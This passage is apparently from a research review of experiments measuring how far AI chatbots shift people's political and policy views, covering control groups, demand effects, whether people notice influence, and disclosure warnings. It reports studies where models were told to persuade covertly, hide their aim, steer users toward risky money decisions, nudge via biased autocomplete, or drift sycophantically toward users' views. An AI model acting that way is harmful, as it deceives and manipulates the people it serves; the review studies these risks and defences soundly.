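The same referee pointed out that moving from 100 to 98 on the preference scale is not much of a concession. Rand replied with results from a separate question, which asked how people would vote if the election were held that day. The share choosing Harris was 3.1 percentage points higher among people who had talked to the pro-Harris AI than among those who had talked to the pro-Trump AI, and the share choosing Trump was 2.2 points higher among those who had talked to the pro-Trump AI. In Canada the differences were 8.4 points for Carney and 9.8 for Poilievre. Small moves at the ends of the scale can't account for these results, although the answers are stated intentions rather than votes.

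Lin and colleagues also compared the AIs with versions told not to use facts or evidence. The gap between the opposed AIs fell from 10.0 to 4.2 points in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. One referee called the instruction "extremely lobotomizing" because it also prohibited critical thinking and reason-based persuasion, so the drop can't be attributed to the loss of facts alone.

### A human adviser

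Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) noted in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that studies of persuasive AI conversations typically had no human comparison. They ran an experiment with 5,198 people in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued to one group that illegal immigrants should be eligible for lower, in-state college tuition. Another group watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case. Relative to a control group that watched an irrelevant video, the AI raised support for pro-immigration policies by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, about as much as the teacher's video, which raised it by 0.35.

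A second experiment, with 5,267 people and three issues, compared a newer Claude model with real campaign adverts lasting 30–60 seconds. The adverts did slightly better on the five-point scale, but the share of people who supported each policy did not differ between the two. These effects don't account for time, and an advert takes much less of a voter's time than a conversation.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was clearly more persuasive than humans when both held live text conversations. Their four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a persuader, without being told whether it was human. The AIs included versions of Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini, all instructed to persuade by providing information. The control group chatted with GPT-4o about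 a non-political topic.

| Human persuaders | Effect compared with an unrelated chat | AI's lead over them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI was nearly three times as persuasive as the ordinary workers but only about one and a half times as persuasive as the debaters. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Their coaching consisted of two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them argue with the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. The AI's 4.1-point lead comes from the coaching experiment alone, and the comparable lead before coaching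 was 6.0 points. The debaters themselves improved by only 1.0 point, which is small enough to be chance.

Comparing an AI with human advisers leaves large differences in speed and length. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, whereas the AI produced 294 words in under a second. The researchers therefore added an AI that waited about as long as a debater and wrote messages of about the same length. With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared (a difference of 0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6), and its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. This strongly suggests that the AI won by supplying more material rather than by arguing more skilfully. But the researchers restricted speed and length together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

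In the fourth experiment, people talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers, and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The AI's effect was more than three times as large, but this ratio is very uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The 14.7-pence difference between them is estimated more precisely, with an interval of 11.3 to 18.1 pence.

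All these human persuaders were typing to strangers. As Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge, a friend or doctor whom the person already trusts might do better, and so might someone speaking face to face. The table therefore doesn't show how a chatbot compares with a person's own doctor. AI's lead over the human persuaders also depends on when researchers measure it. When they asked people about the policies again 5 to 10 months later, the lead had shrunk to 1.5 points.

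### Another AI model, and a slant that all models share

Comparing two models helps someone choose between them. Lin and colleagues found a gap of 11.0 points between the opposed Canadian AIs when both ran on GPT, and the gap was not significantly different when they ran on DeepSeek or Llama. Rand took this as a sign that the results did not depend on the model. But the interval for Llama runs from 8.5 points below GPT to 3.7 above it, so there could still be a sizeable difference. In Poland the gap was 7.6 points with GPT and 11.3 with DeepSeek, which was also not a statistically significant difference.

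More people would make such a comparison more precise, but precision doesn't help if the models have the same slant. Split each model's effect into a part that all models share and a part of its own:

effect of model A − effect of model B = (shared + own A) − (shared + own B) = own A − own B.

Comparing two advisers with each other cancels out any effect they share, however large. In the invented experiment, the adviser and its rival each raised support for the charge by 9 points, perhaps because both gave the same arguments for it and left out the same objection. The difference between them is exactly zero, and comparisons with more models that had the same habits would also give zero. When DeliberationBench found similar results across six models, the control group's chat about travel made it possible to tell a shared influence from none.

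Models could realistically share a slant, since most larger ones lean slightly left. Rand also reports that in opening arguments the team collected from 12 models, overall accuracy varied a good deal, but the arguments for Trump were consistently less accurate than those for Harris. The researchers found this pattern by comparing the arguments for the two candidates, which a ranking of the models by overall accuracy would not have shown.

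Comparing AI users with people who don't use AI measures the adviser's full effect only if whatever the second group uses instead lacks the same slant. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, people who used search moved toward progressive statements as much as AI users did, and the shift was visible only in comparison with topics that people hadn't researched.

### When everyone uses AI

An unassisted control group is harder to find when most people already use chatbots. Suppose the researcher in the invented experiment waits a month before asking for final ratings, and 40% of the "nothing" group ask a chatbot about the charge in the meantime. If the chatbot moves them by the usual 9 points, the group's average rises from 50 to 53.6. The adviser's measured effect then drops from 9 points to 5.4, even though the adviser is just as persuasive. A researcher who didn't know about the chatbot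 use would underestimate the adviser's effect. Knowing the 40% figure, the researcher could divide 5.4 by 0.6 to recover the original 9 points, provided that those chatbots had the same effect as the adviser.

Single-session experiments avoid most of this because the control group has little chance to consult a chatbot before the final rating. But they can't remove the influence of chatbots that participants consulted before the first rating. If Ana asked a chatbot about the charge last week and went from 60 to 69, she enters the experiment at 69. Hearing the same arguments again may hardly move her, and the experiment will then record a small effect because the earlier conversation has already moved her 9 points.

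Other baselines are changing too. Luettgau and colleagues point out that most search engines now offer AI features such as result summaries, so a group assigned to web search today would partly be using AI. Hackenburg and colleagues had to disable copying and pasting for everyone to keep AI-written text out of the human conversations. This may have slowed humans who would otherwise have used prepared answers. Their coached debaters still learned from an AI. After seeing what it would have said, they wrote messages that were 19% longer and made 54% more checkable claims per conversation.

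Researchers could pay a random group of people to give up chatbots for several months. Those people would still read AI-written posts and talk to friends who had asked a chatbot for advice. Comparing them with people who kept using chatbots would show the effect of one person stopping while others continue. That effect could be very small even if AI had changed the views of the whole society.

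## Has the person's mind changed, or only the answer they give?

After ten minutes with a chatbot that argues for the congestion charge, Ana raises her rating from 60 to 68. With random assignment and a suitable baseline, researchers can find out whether such conversations raise people's ratings. But Ana's view might not have changed. If she guessed that the researchers wanted a higher number and gave them one, her answer shows a demand effect.

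Conversations with an AI make that guess easy. In an ordinary survey experiment, people read only one version of a text, so to help the researchers they would have to work out what the other groups read and what difference the researchers expect. Ana has almost nothing to work out, because she rates the charge, hears ten minutes of arguments for it and then sees the same question again.

A control group that chats about travel doesn't solve the problem, because nothing in a travel chat hints at which rating of the charge would be welcome. de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, give a way of thinking about this that splits a measured effect into three parts:

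measured effect = true effect + demand in the advised group − demand in the control group.

Demand cancels out only if it is equal in both groups. If Ana's group adds 5 points to be helpful and the travel group adds none, the study will show a 5-point shift even if the AI persuaded nobody. The election experiments in which two AIs argued for opposite candidates are more vulnerable to this error. Each group got a clear hint, and the hints pointed in opposite directions, so any demand in either group widens the measured gap between them.

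Giving every group the same task makes it harder for participants to guess what result the researchers expect. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 Americans discussed a political issue with a chatbot that posed as a supporter of their own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with them. Participants may well have guessed that the study was about polarization, but to bias the results they would also have had to guess which combination the researchers expected to reduce it.

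### Putting limits on a demand effect

De Quidt and colleagues create demand on purpose and measure how far it moves people's answers. The researchers tell some participants that they hope for higher answers and others that they hope for lower ones. If the unspoken demand in the experiment is no stronger than these messages, the answer people would give without any demand lies between the two groups' answers.

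Here is how the method would work for the congestion charge, with invented average ratings.

| Group | Told "we expect higher" | Told nothing | Told "we expect lower" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advised | 63 | 62 | 59 |
| Not advised | 56 | 54 | 53 |

The ordinary comparison gives an effect of 62 − 54 = 8 points. If demand had inflated the advised group's ratings and depressed the other group's, the effect would be 59 − 56 = 3 points, which is the lower limit. The upper limit, if demand had done the reverse, is 63 − 53 = 10 points. The adviser's true effect is then between 3 and 10 points, so demand can't account for all of the 8-point difference.

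The limits depend on how forcefully the researchers state their wishes. In an earlier version of the paper, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2017) describe two kinds of message. The strong one told participants they would be doing the researchers a favour by, for example, working more than they normally would. The mild one said only that the researchers expected people to work more. Across 11 standard tasks, such as sharing money with a stranger or choosing between gambles, the gap between people asked for more and people asked for less was about 0.25 to 1 SD with the strong messages and about 0.1 to 0.3 SD with the mild ones.

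The average bound in the published paper is 0.13 SD over the 11 tasks. That figure must come from the mild messages, since even the smallest gap from the strong messages was about twice as large.

In the eight-week study of covert persuasion, one open conversation shifted people's answers by 0.36 SD, and the covert chatbot shifted them by 0.034 SD. If demand added 0.13 SD to the open conversation's shift, 0.23 SD would remain. Even if demand also pushed the control group 0.13 SD the other way, 0.10 SD would remain. The covert chatbot's shift is about a quarter of 0.13 SD, so demand could easily account for all of it. If people resisted, demand could instead have hidden a somewhat larger effect. But the covert chatbot gave its users few hints about what anyone wanted, so demand of that size is less likely in its case.

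The larger shift can be taken as a real change of mind only if the mild messages are the right comparison, because a request for a favour can move people's answers by more than 0.36 SD. A persuasive chatbot is arguably closer to the mild message, since nobody asks participants to do the researchers a favour. But the chatbot hints at the desired answer for ten minutes, while the mild message does so in one sentence.

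### Do participants try to help?

In political surveys, people mostly don't seem to change their answers to suit the researcher. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five well-known designs with more than 12,000 participants. In one, people read about a white supremacist group that wanted to hold a rally, and one version of the article stressed the group's right to free speech. A random share of participants were given either a hint of the study's purpose or the hypothesis itself, and this did not change the treatment effects. Offering some participants money to answer as the researchers hoped sometimes made a difference, but not on average across the experiments.

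Gaurav Sood objects in *Hey! Participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* that many of the participants may not have taken in what the researchers told them. Between 25% and 35% of people who had been told nothing could pick out the hypothesis, some no doubt by luck. Telling people raised that share by at most 25 percentage points, and usually by 10 or less in the more representative samples. If one extra person in ten learns the hypothesis, and each of them shifts by 0.3 SD to please the researchers, the group's average moves by 0.03 SD, which an experiment could easily miss.

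Newer experiments partly answer Sood. In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2025) tested 2,254 people and confirmed that telling them the hypothesis significantly changed what they thought the study was about. But telling them had no detectable effect on how they shared money, judged a moral dilemma or responded to an exercise meant to change their attitudes toward a group.

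*A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combines 252 effects from 52 psychology studies in which researchers gave participants cues about the hypothesis. On average, the cues moved answers 0.21 standard deviations (SD) toward the hypothesis. But effects varied so much that a new study could plausibly find anything from a shift of 0.89 SD toward the hypothesis to 0.46 SD away from it. Some participants evidently resist being told what to do, so the cues can hide a real effect as well as create a false one.

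Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, asked whether a dishonest researcher could use demand to reverse a well-established result. One such result is that people tend to overpay for long shots. Students offered $1.87 on average for a one-in-ten chance of winning $10, which is worth $1. Students asked to offer less as a favour to the researchers still offered about $1.74. Demand reversed none of the expected differences among students or in two online samples. However, where the true difference should have been zero, strong demand produced false positives in the larger online samples. Studies that use thousands of people to detect very small shifts could have the same problem.

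de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, conclude from a review of the evidence that the potential impact is limited and that good design is normally enough to deal with it. They had already reached this conclusion in *Experimenter Demand Effects* (2024), a handbook chapter with the same abstract, so it is not a response to the latest chatbot experiments. The three also helped to write some of the main studies on the subject, including the bounding paper and the one by Winichakul and colleagues.

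### From short surveys to long conversations

These findings may not carry over fully to AI advisers. Mummolo and Peterson expected demand effects to be small in online surveys partly because nobody is there to give participants cues, which in laboratories come mainly from contact with the researchers. A chatbot brings back something like that contact by replying to what people say, thanking them for good points and returning to points they haven't conceded. People may find it awkward to finish a friendly exchange by giving the same rating as before.

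Unlike players in economic games, people answering attitude questions also lose no money by giving the answer they think the researcher wants. That difference may matter less than it seems, since de Quidt and colleagues found little evidence that people were harder to influence when real money was at stake.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) suggests that people don't simply give a chatbot the answer they think is expected. In its experiment, 1,500 British adults talked with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies, as outreach from a campaign promoting that policy. One group first saw the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its aim. Their support rose by 6.3 points out of 100, compared with 12.6 points among people who saw no notice. If participants had only been giving the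 expected answer, seeing the instructions should have made the shift larger.

However, the notice revealed the campaign's aim, not the researchers' hypothesis. A participant who read that a chatbot was about to manipulate her might have concluded that the researchers wanted her to resist, in which case some of the drop was itself a demand effect. The experiment is strong evidence against the idea that people obey the chatbot, but weaker evidence against the idea that they try to please the researchers.

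### Asking again in disguise

A researcher can also wait and ask the question again in what looks like an unrelated study. Walter did this in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (2025), after an experiment on American support for Ukraine. In December 2024, 811 Americans chose one of seven positions, from stopping all support (1) to doing whatever it takes for Ukraine to win (7). Walter excluded people who chose the middle option, which was to keep support at its current level. The others could then talk to GPT-4o for up to six minutes.

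One group talked to a chatbot that was instructed to move people to the middle option, with separate arguments for those who wanted less support and those who wanted more. The control group's bot was told to make people feel validated, give them facts that supported their position and leave them more confident in it, although Walter calls this bot neutral. Everyone then described a favourite holiday, as a distraction, before answering the question again.

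| Change in position | Validating bot (418 people) | Depolarizing bot (393 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Closer to the middle | 9.1% | 32.8% |
| Further from the middle | 6.7% | 4.6% |
| Same answer | 83.7% | 62.1% |
| Other side, same distance | 0.5% | 0.5% |

On average, the depolarizing bot brought people 0.39 scale points closer to the middle than the validating bot did. The gap between liberals and conservatives shrank from 1.86 to 1.58 points among people who used the depolarizing bot and grew from 1.80 to 1.84 among those who used the validating bot.

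Walter gives several reasons to doubt that demand explains this. The effect is about 0.42 SD, more than three times the 0.13 SD bound, and it was unclear whether an open mind or a firm one would look better. These arguments are less convincing because each bot supported a particular answer. The depolarizing bot was instructed to say that the middle position was best, so participants knew which answer it was promoting, and the validating bot supported the answer the person had already given. Demand could therefore have pushed the two groups in opposite directions, so the allowance for it should be closer to 0.26 SD. That would still leave an effect of about 0.16 SD.

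The follow-up is better evidence that people's minds had changed. About 29 days later, 70.1% of the participants took what appeared to be a different study, with another researcher's name, a new layout and colours, and unrelated questions around the original one about Ukraine. The two groups still differed significantly. Selective dropout is unlikely to explain this, because the people who came back had shown almost the same effect in the first session as the full sample.

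If the disguise worked, people were not still trying to please the first researcher. Politeness toward the chatbot is also an unlikely explanation, because the conversation had taken place a month earlier. But some participants may have recognized the question, which had the same seven options and appeared on the same recruitment platform. Others may have remembered their last answer and repeated it to be consistent, even if they first gave it to be helpful.

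An effect that disappears in a disguised follow-up is harder to interpret. Kim and colleagues also presented their second survey as unrelated to the first. It took place at least four weeks later, and 82% of participants completed it. In the first session, a chatbot that claimed to be from the other party but agreed with the participant had reduced the gap in warmth between the two parties by about 5 points out of 100. By the second survey, this and nearly all the other effects had disappeared. As the researchers acknowledge, participants' feelings might really have changed for a short time, or they might have been reacting to the setting.

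### How much did the validating bot contribute?

A disguise can't correct for an unusual control group. If the validating bot hardened people's views in December, the difference between the groups would still be there in January and would look like depolarization in Walter's comparison.

The bot doesn't seem to have pushed many people away from the middle. Only 6.7% of its group moved that way, and the group's liberals and conservatives drifted apart by 0.04 points. It may have had more influence by keeping people where they were. Everyone in the study started away from the middle, so some would probably have drifted toward it by chance. The bot praised their first answer, which gave them a reason to repeat it. In the table, people the bot kept in place look the same as people who would not have moved anyway.

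Walter's second experiment gives a rough idea of how large this influence might be. In August 2025, Americans with a view on reducing immigration talked to the depolarizing AI or to another participant with opposing views, or read a list of arguments. The human persuaders had the same list and could earn $1 for moving their partner toward the middle. The AI and the text both moved people significantly closer to the middle. The smaller change among people who talked to a human could have been chance, and the three groups did not differ significantly.

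The 275 persuaders also moved 0.12 points toward the middle, although nobody had been told to move them. In the first experiment's control group, the net movement was about 0.02 points if each person who moved did so by one step. If an impartial bot would have allowed a drift of 0.12 points, the validating bot accounts for about 0.10 of the 0.39-point effect, or roughly a quarter. That share is probably too high, because the persuaders had spent the conversation arguing for the middle position and may have partly convinced themselves. The topic was also different. So most of the effect probably came from the depolarizing bot, but it would have been smaller in a comparison with a neutral one.

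Because everyone in the second experiment got some form of persuasion, it can't separate the effect of persuasion from drift or demand effects that all three groups shared. It can only show that the AI had no clear advantage over a human or a page of text.

### Answers that express loyalty

People may also choose an answer to show whose side they are on, which is called expressive responding. A supporter of the governing party might say unemployment has fallen when she suspects it has risen. Two studies from 2015, *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* by Bullock and colleagues and *You Cannot Be Serious* by Prior and colleagues, tested this by offering some people money for correct answers to factual questions. Democrats and Republicans who were offered money disagreed less than those who were not. So at least part of the usual gap between the parties came from people who could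 have given a more accurate answer but had no reason to.

Like demand, this habit does little harm in an experiment if it is equally strong in both groups. But a conversation can change how much people want to display their loyalty. If the chatbot annoyed Ana by criticizing her party, she might find the case for the charge convincing and still keep her rating at 60, and the study would miss a real shift. If the chatbot made her feel less attached to the party, she might report a view she had held all along, and the study would record a shift that never happened.

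Paying Ana for accuracy could help show whether some of her answers reflect what she believes. A researcher could ask her how much a similar charge cut traffic in another city and pay her if she came close to the measured figure. If the adviser changed her answer even with money at stake, she probably believes the new figure, or at least thinks it is the one the researcher will count as correct.

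Paying for correct answers can't help with the question of whether the charge is fair to poorer drivers, because the researcher would need to know which answer is correct, and that is what people disagree about. Rewarding one side would only buy agreement. The same is true of whether it is wrong to eat meat or to lie to protect a friend. A flat payment for honesty doesn't work either, since nobody can check whether the person was honest. Even someone who wants to be honest may not have a settled view to report.

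### What people do

When researchers can't pay people for right answers, they can ask them to give something up instead. Walter's participants could follow a link to an article about the war, or copy a ready-made message asking their representative in Congress for more aid, less aid or something in between. Very few did either, and the groups did not differ significantly. Walter could see who copied a message but not who sent one. In the immigration experiment, people chose how much of a $1 bonus to give to someone with the opposite view, and every group gave 20 to 25 cents on average.

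Walter is therefore cautious about whether the change in stated opinions would affect behaviour. But the evidence is weak both for and against an effect. If 3% of people normally click on such a link, an experiment with about 400 people in each group would probably miss a rise to less than about 7%. Sharing money with an opponent also tests goodwill, and someone can change her mind about immigration without becoming more generous.

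AI conversations can change behaviour when the AI asks for a specific action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, participants who wanted to sign a petition had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address and agree to receive updates from the organisation. In the second of two experiments, a persuasive conversation raised the share who completed these steps by 19.7 percentage points. As with the donations to Save the Children, people gave up something real, so the result is harder to dismiss as a convenient answer. However, participants could still have signed to be helpful, because the AI had made it clear that it was asking them to sign.

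Signing is also poor evidence that someone's opinion has changed. Across 15 combinations of models and instructions, attitude change and the number of signatures were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.05). With only 15 points, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, but other results are also consistent with a weak link. Of eight strategies, telling the AI to supply information about the issue was the best for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures. The AI changed attitudes mainly among people who hadn't supported the cause, but increased signing mainly among people who already did. If Ana already favours the congestion charge, a chatbot could get her to sign a petition for it without changing her opinion.

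## Do people notice that an AI adviser has moved them?

Suppose an AI adviser argues for the congestion charge and moves Ana from 60 to 68, and she would have stayed at 60 without it. She may not notice her view has changed. She may notice a change but think it was only a point or two. She may know she moved 8 points but attribute it to a bad week of traffic. Or she may recognize that the AI changed her view and still believe its account was balanced. Researchers need a separate question for each of these possibilities, and something to check the answer against.

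| What Ana may miss | What to ask her | What to check the answer against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| That her view changed | What rating did you give before the chat? | The rating she gave |
| How far it changed | How many points did you move? | The difference between her two ratings |
| That the AI caused it | What would your rating be if you hadn't talked to the AI? | The ratings of a randomly assigned group that didn't |
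| That the AI was slanted | Was its account balanced? | Its instructions, or independent judges' ratings of its text |

The third check works only for groups, so a study can show that people on average underestimate how much the adviser influenced them, but it can't prove Ana wrong if she denies that it influenced her.

### Why asking "did this change your mind?" isn't enough

Surveys often ask people directly whether something changed their view, and in DeliberationBench 44% of participants said that a chat had changed theirs. Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, found that people often report how much they support something now, rather than how much their support has changed. An opponent of the charge whose support rises from 20 to 30 still dislikes it, so he may well say that the chat made him less supportive. A larger sample wouldn't correct this error in direction.

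Graham and Coppock found that letting people state their current view first substantially reduced the exaggeration. They recommend asking what the person's view would be if she did not know the information. This version gets the direction wrong far less often, and that still holds after the corrections in a later note, *Errata*. But Ana still has to guess at a view she never held, so this version can't replace a pre/post measure and a control group.

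People may misremember their earlier views, so memory is not a safe substitute for a recorded answer. In a 1973 experiment by the psychologists George Goethals and Richard Reckman, school students discussed busing pupils to integrate schools. One member of each group was secretly working for the researchers and argued against the others. The students' views shifted, and they then remembered their original views as closer to their new ones, even though they knew the researchers could check.

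People may also be bad at identifying what influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. People are sometimes unaware of what influenced them, of their own response, or of the link between the two. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair furthest to the right, but nobody gave its position as a reason. On this account, people usually explain a choice by giving whatever reason seems plausible. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) objects that the review was selective and that demand effects could account for the data. For instance, a shopper may have sensed that "it was on the right" was not the sort of answer the interviewer wanted.

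*Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) describes an experiment in which people filled in a paper survey about moral principles and current controversies, and a magic trick then reversed some of their answers. Participants missed most of the reversals, and 69% missed at least one of two. Many gave coherent arguments for the opposite of what they had said moments earlier. This is called choice blindness. It doesn't show that their moral views had changed, since some may have had no firm view to begin with. But it means that if Ana argues fluently for the charge after the chat, her arguments are weak evidence that she held that view before, or that those reasons moved her.

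### Writing with an opinionated assistant

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) ran an early test with AI, reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had a GPT-3 assistant that the researchers had set up to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. Whenever the writer paused, the assistant suggested a continuation in grey text, which the writer could accept word by word with the tab key.

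Afterwards, 45% of people with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone, an effect of 0.22 SD. The critical assistant shifted answers by 0.19 SD in the opposite direction.

Few people noticed that the assistant favored one side. Independent judges found that 86% of the full sentences it suggested supported its assigned side. Yet only 10% of the people who agreed with that side said the suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 30% of those who disagreed with it.

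The evidence that people didn't notice the influence is weaker. About 34% of those who agreed with the assistant, and 20% of those who didn't, said that it had inspired or changed their thinking. Jakesch and colleagues conclude that people were often unaware of its effect. But a rise from 35% to 45% requires only one person in ten to have answered differently, so the people who reported being influenced could in principle include everyone whose answer changed.

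The researchers did not ask for people's views at the start, because they worried that participants would then feel committed to a position. Instead they asked at the end what people had thought before the discussion, but the assistant had shifted those recollections too, by 0.14 SD. Subtracting the recalled view from the final one would therefore have understated the assistant's effect. The understatement would be roughly two-thirds if the 0.14 SD is a gap between an assisted group and the people who wrote alone, or roughly a third if it is a gap between the two assisted groups, which finished about 0.41 SD apart. The shifted memories also blur the comparison between people who agreed and disagreed with the assistant, because someone it had won over might remember having agreed all along.

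Sterling Williams-Ceci, working with Jakesch and others, later avoided this problem by recording people's views weeks in advance. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the team's two experiments with 2,582 people. In the first, people wrote an essay about standardized testing. Those whose autocomplete favoured the tests ended up nearly half a point more favourable to them on a five-point scale than those who wrote alone. Reading the AI's arguments as a list before writing, as a third group did, had a smaller effect.

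In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the views of 1,097 people in advance on four topics, including the death penalty and fracking. Those given a biased assistant moved toward its side, while the control group did not move. Most people called the assistant reasonable and balanced, and most denied that it had influenced them. The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards, but neither step reduced the shift. Because the participants were split among several groups, the experiment could have missed a modest reduction, but it showed no sign of the large one the researchers had expected.

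People who notice how an AI has changed their writing don't necessarily reject the result. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 2,939 people write paragraphs of political opinion with and without AI help. Readers found the writers more opinionated when they had used AI, among other distortions. The writers objected to many of these distortions but preferred the AI-assisted text even when they knew about them.

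### How much movement do people perceive?

*Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared perceived with measured influence in a debate. The researchers recruited 266 Americans and assigned each person one of 50 topics, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. Two groups debated with GPT-4o for at least ten minutes while it argued against their initial view. In one of these groups, GPT-4o also had personal details about the participant. A control group read a single opposing statement and could search the web.

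The standard chatbot had little effect on people's own views. Counting shifts in either direction, their views changed by an average of 0.87 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.75 in the control group, a difference that could easily be chance. The chatbot's stated position moved by 1.2 points, so the gap between person and chatbot closed mostly because the chatbot's position moved toward the person's.

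Jiang and colleagues conclude that people saw the gap between themselves and the chatbot close by much less than it really did. The measured gap closed by 1.77 points out of a possible 4, or 44%. Participants also rated their similarity to the chatbot on a nine-point scale, and this perceived gap closed by 2.32 points out of a possible 8, or 29%. With the personalized chatbot, the figures were 48% measured and 36% perceived. People noticed roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the movement, assuming that "very different" on the similarity scale means about the same as complete disagreement on the other.

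The shift was mainly in the AI's position, so this is evidence about whether people notice sycophancy. Someone who doesn't notice how far a chatbot has shifted toward her view may mistake its agreement for independent support. The study can't show whether people underestimate shifts in their own views, because their views hardly shifted.

### What remains when people know the AI's aim?

Researchers can also tell people what the AI is trying to do and measure how much of the shift remains. If Ana learns before the chat that the AI will argue for the charge and she still moves by 8 points, her shift did not depend on not knowing the AI's aim. If she moves by only 3, the other 5 points did depend on not knowing it in some way. The disclosure may have helped her notice weak arguments or made her stop listening to good ones.

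In the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, reading the chatbot's instructions beforehand cut the shift from 12.6 points to 6.3. A third group saw only a prominent "AI-generated" label, modelled on the European Union's rule that chatbots must be identified as AI. This group shifted by 13.1 points, and the analysis ruled out an effect of the label larger than 3.7 points in either direction. Almost everyone (98%) remembered the label, but it gave them no new information, because 98–99% of people in every group, including the one with no label, knew they had talked to an AI.

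Everyone already knew that the chatbot was campaigning for the policy, so people who read its instructions mainly learned what method it used and that it had been ordered to hide what it was doing. People who read the instructions were more aware afterwards that someone had tried to persuade them, and reported arguing back more. The experiment can't show which part of the disclosure mattered most.

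A much vaguer warning can also work. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told people that AI models can sound confident, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasize one side of an issue. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, such warnings cut the shift in views by 48% (95% interval 37% to 60%). In the second experiment, also telling some people which side the chatbot would take made no detectable difference. They could probably tell once it started arguing.

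The 48% figure is less certain than its interval suggests. Averaged in points, the warnings reduced the shift by 2.1, only a quarter of the 8.4-point average shift without a warning. The two averaging methods probably weight the topics differently. But the chatbot nearly always argued against the person's starting view, so part of the 8.4 points may be drift toward the average, which no warning would reduce. If so, the warnings removed more than a quarter of the real persuasion.

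One possible reason a warning would weaken the effect of a conversation but not of autocomplete is that people in a conversation can see which arguments come from the chatbot, so they know what to discount. Someone writing with an assistant turns its suggestions into her own essay. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that people might adjust their stated attitude to fit what they have written, infer their attitude from it, or find the suggested arguments easier to bring to mind. A warning about the AI may not lead them to distrust their own sentences. But the shift appeared even among the roughly 30% who accepted no suggestions, so this can't be the whole explanation unless suggestions also shape what people write unaided. Giving the same warning in both settings, on the same topics, would test this better than comparing separate studies.

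### Finding out during the chat or afterwards

The timing of a disclosure matters too. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Rogers and colleagues (2026) asked 488 Americans to seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as nudging someone who asked about money toward risky decisions. About half of them saw notices, starting after the third reply, that named the chatbot's manipulative tactics and the motives behind them. These people moved 3.3 points out of 100 toward the chatbot's goal, compared with 15.3 for people who saw no notices.

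The chatbot recorded its tactic before writing each reply, and the notices were based on that record. Ordinary users would need software that detects tactics from the text alone. Smith and colleagues tried this and found it unreliable. Participants also discussed statements they had rated low at the start, so some of the rise in both groups may be drift toward the average. That drift would not explain the 12-point difference between the groups.

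After the chat, everyone learned the hidden aim and rated the advice a second time, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Rating of the advice | No notices, before the reveal | No notices, after | Notices, before the reveal | Notices, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate | 4.91 | 3.93 | 3.76 | 3.15 |
| Biased | 4.30 | 5.28 | 5.55 | 5.85 |
| I plan to act on some of it | 4.24 | 3.63 | 3.23 | 2.81 |

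People who had seen no notices thought less of the advice once they learned the AI's aim. But they still considered it more accurate than the group with notices had even before the reveal, and they were also more inclined to act on it. Learning the aim late seems to have reduced trust in the advice less than the notices did, although the notices also gave people far more detail about the tactics.

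Smith and colleagues did not ask about the belief again after revealing the chatbot's aim, so it is unknown how much of the 15.3-point shift remained. They asked people whether learning the aim had changed their opinion of the chatbot or its information, but Graham and Coppock found that this kind of direct question about change is unreliable. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) uses a better design for this purpose. Participants chose between keeping a book they had selected and taking a cash bonus, then learned about the sponsored products and made the same choice again. The researchers also scored whether people who reported a bias had identified it correctly, which helps to separate people who noticed the slant from people who suspect bias in everything.

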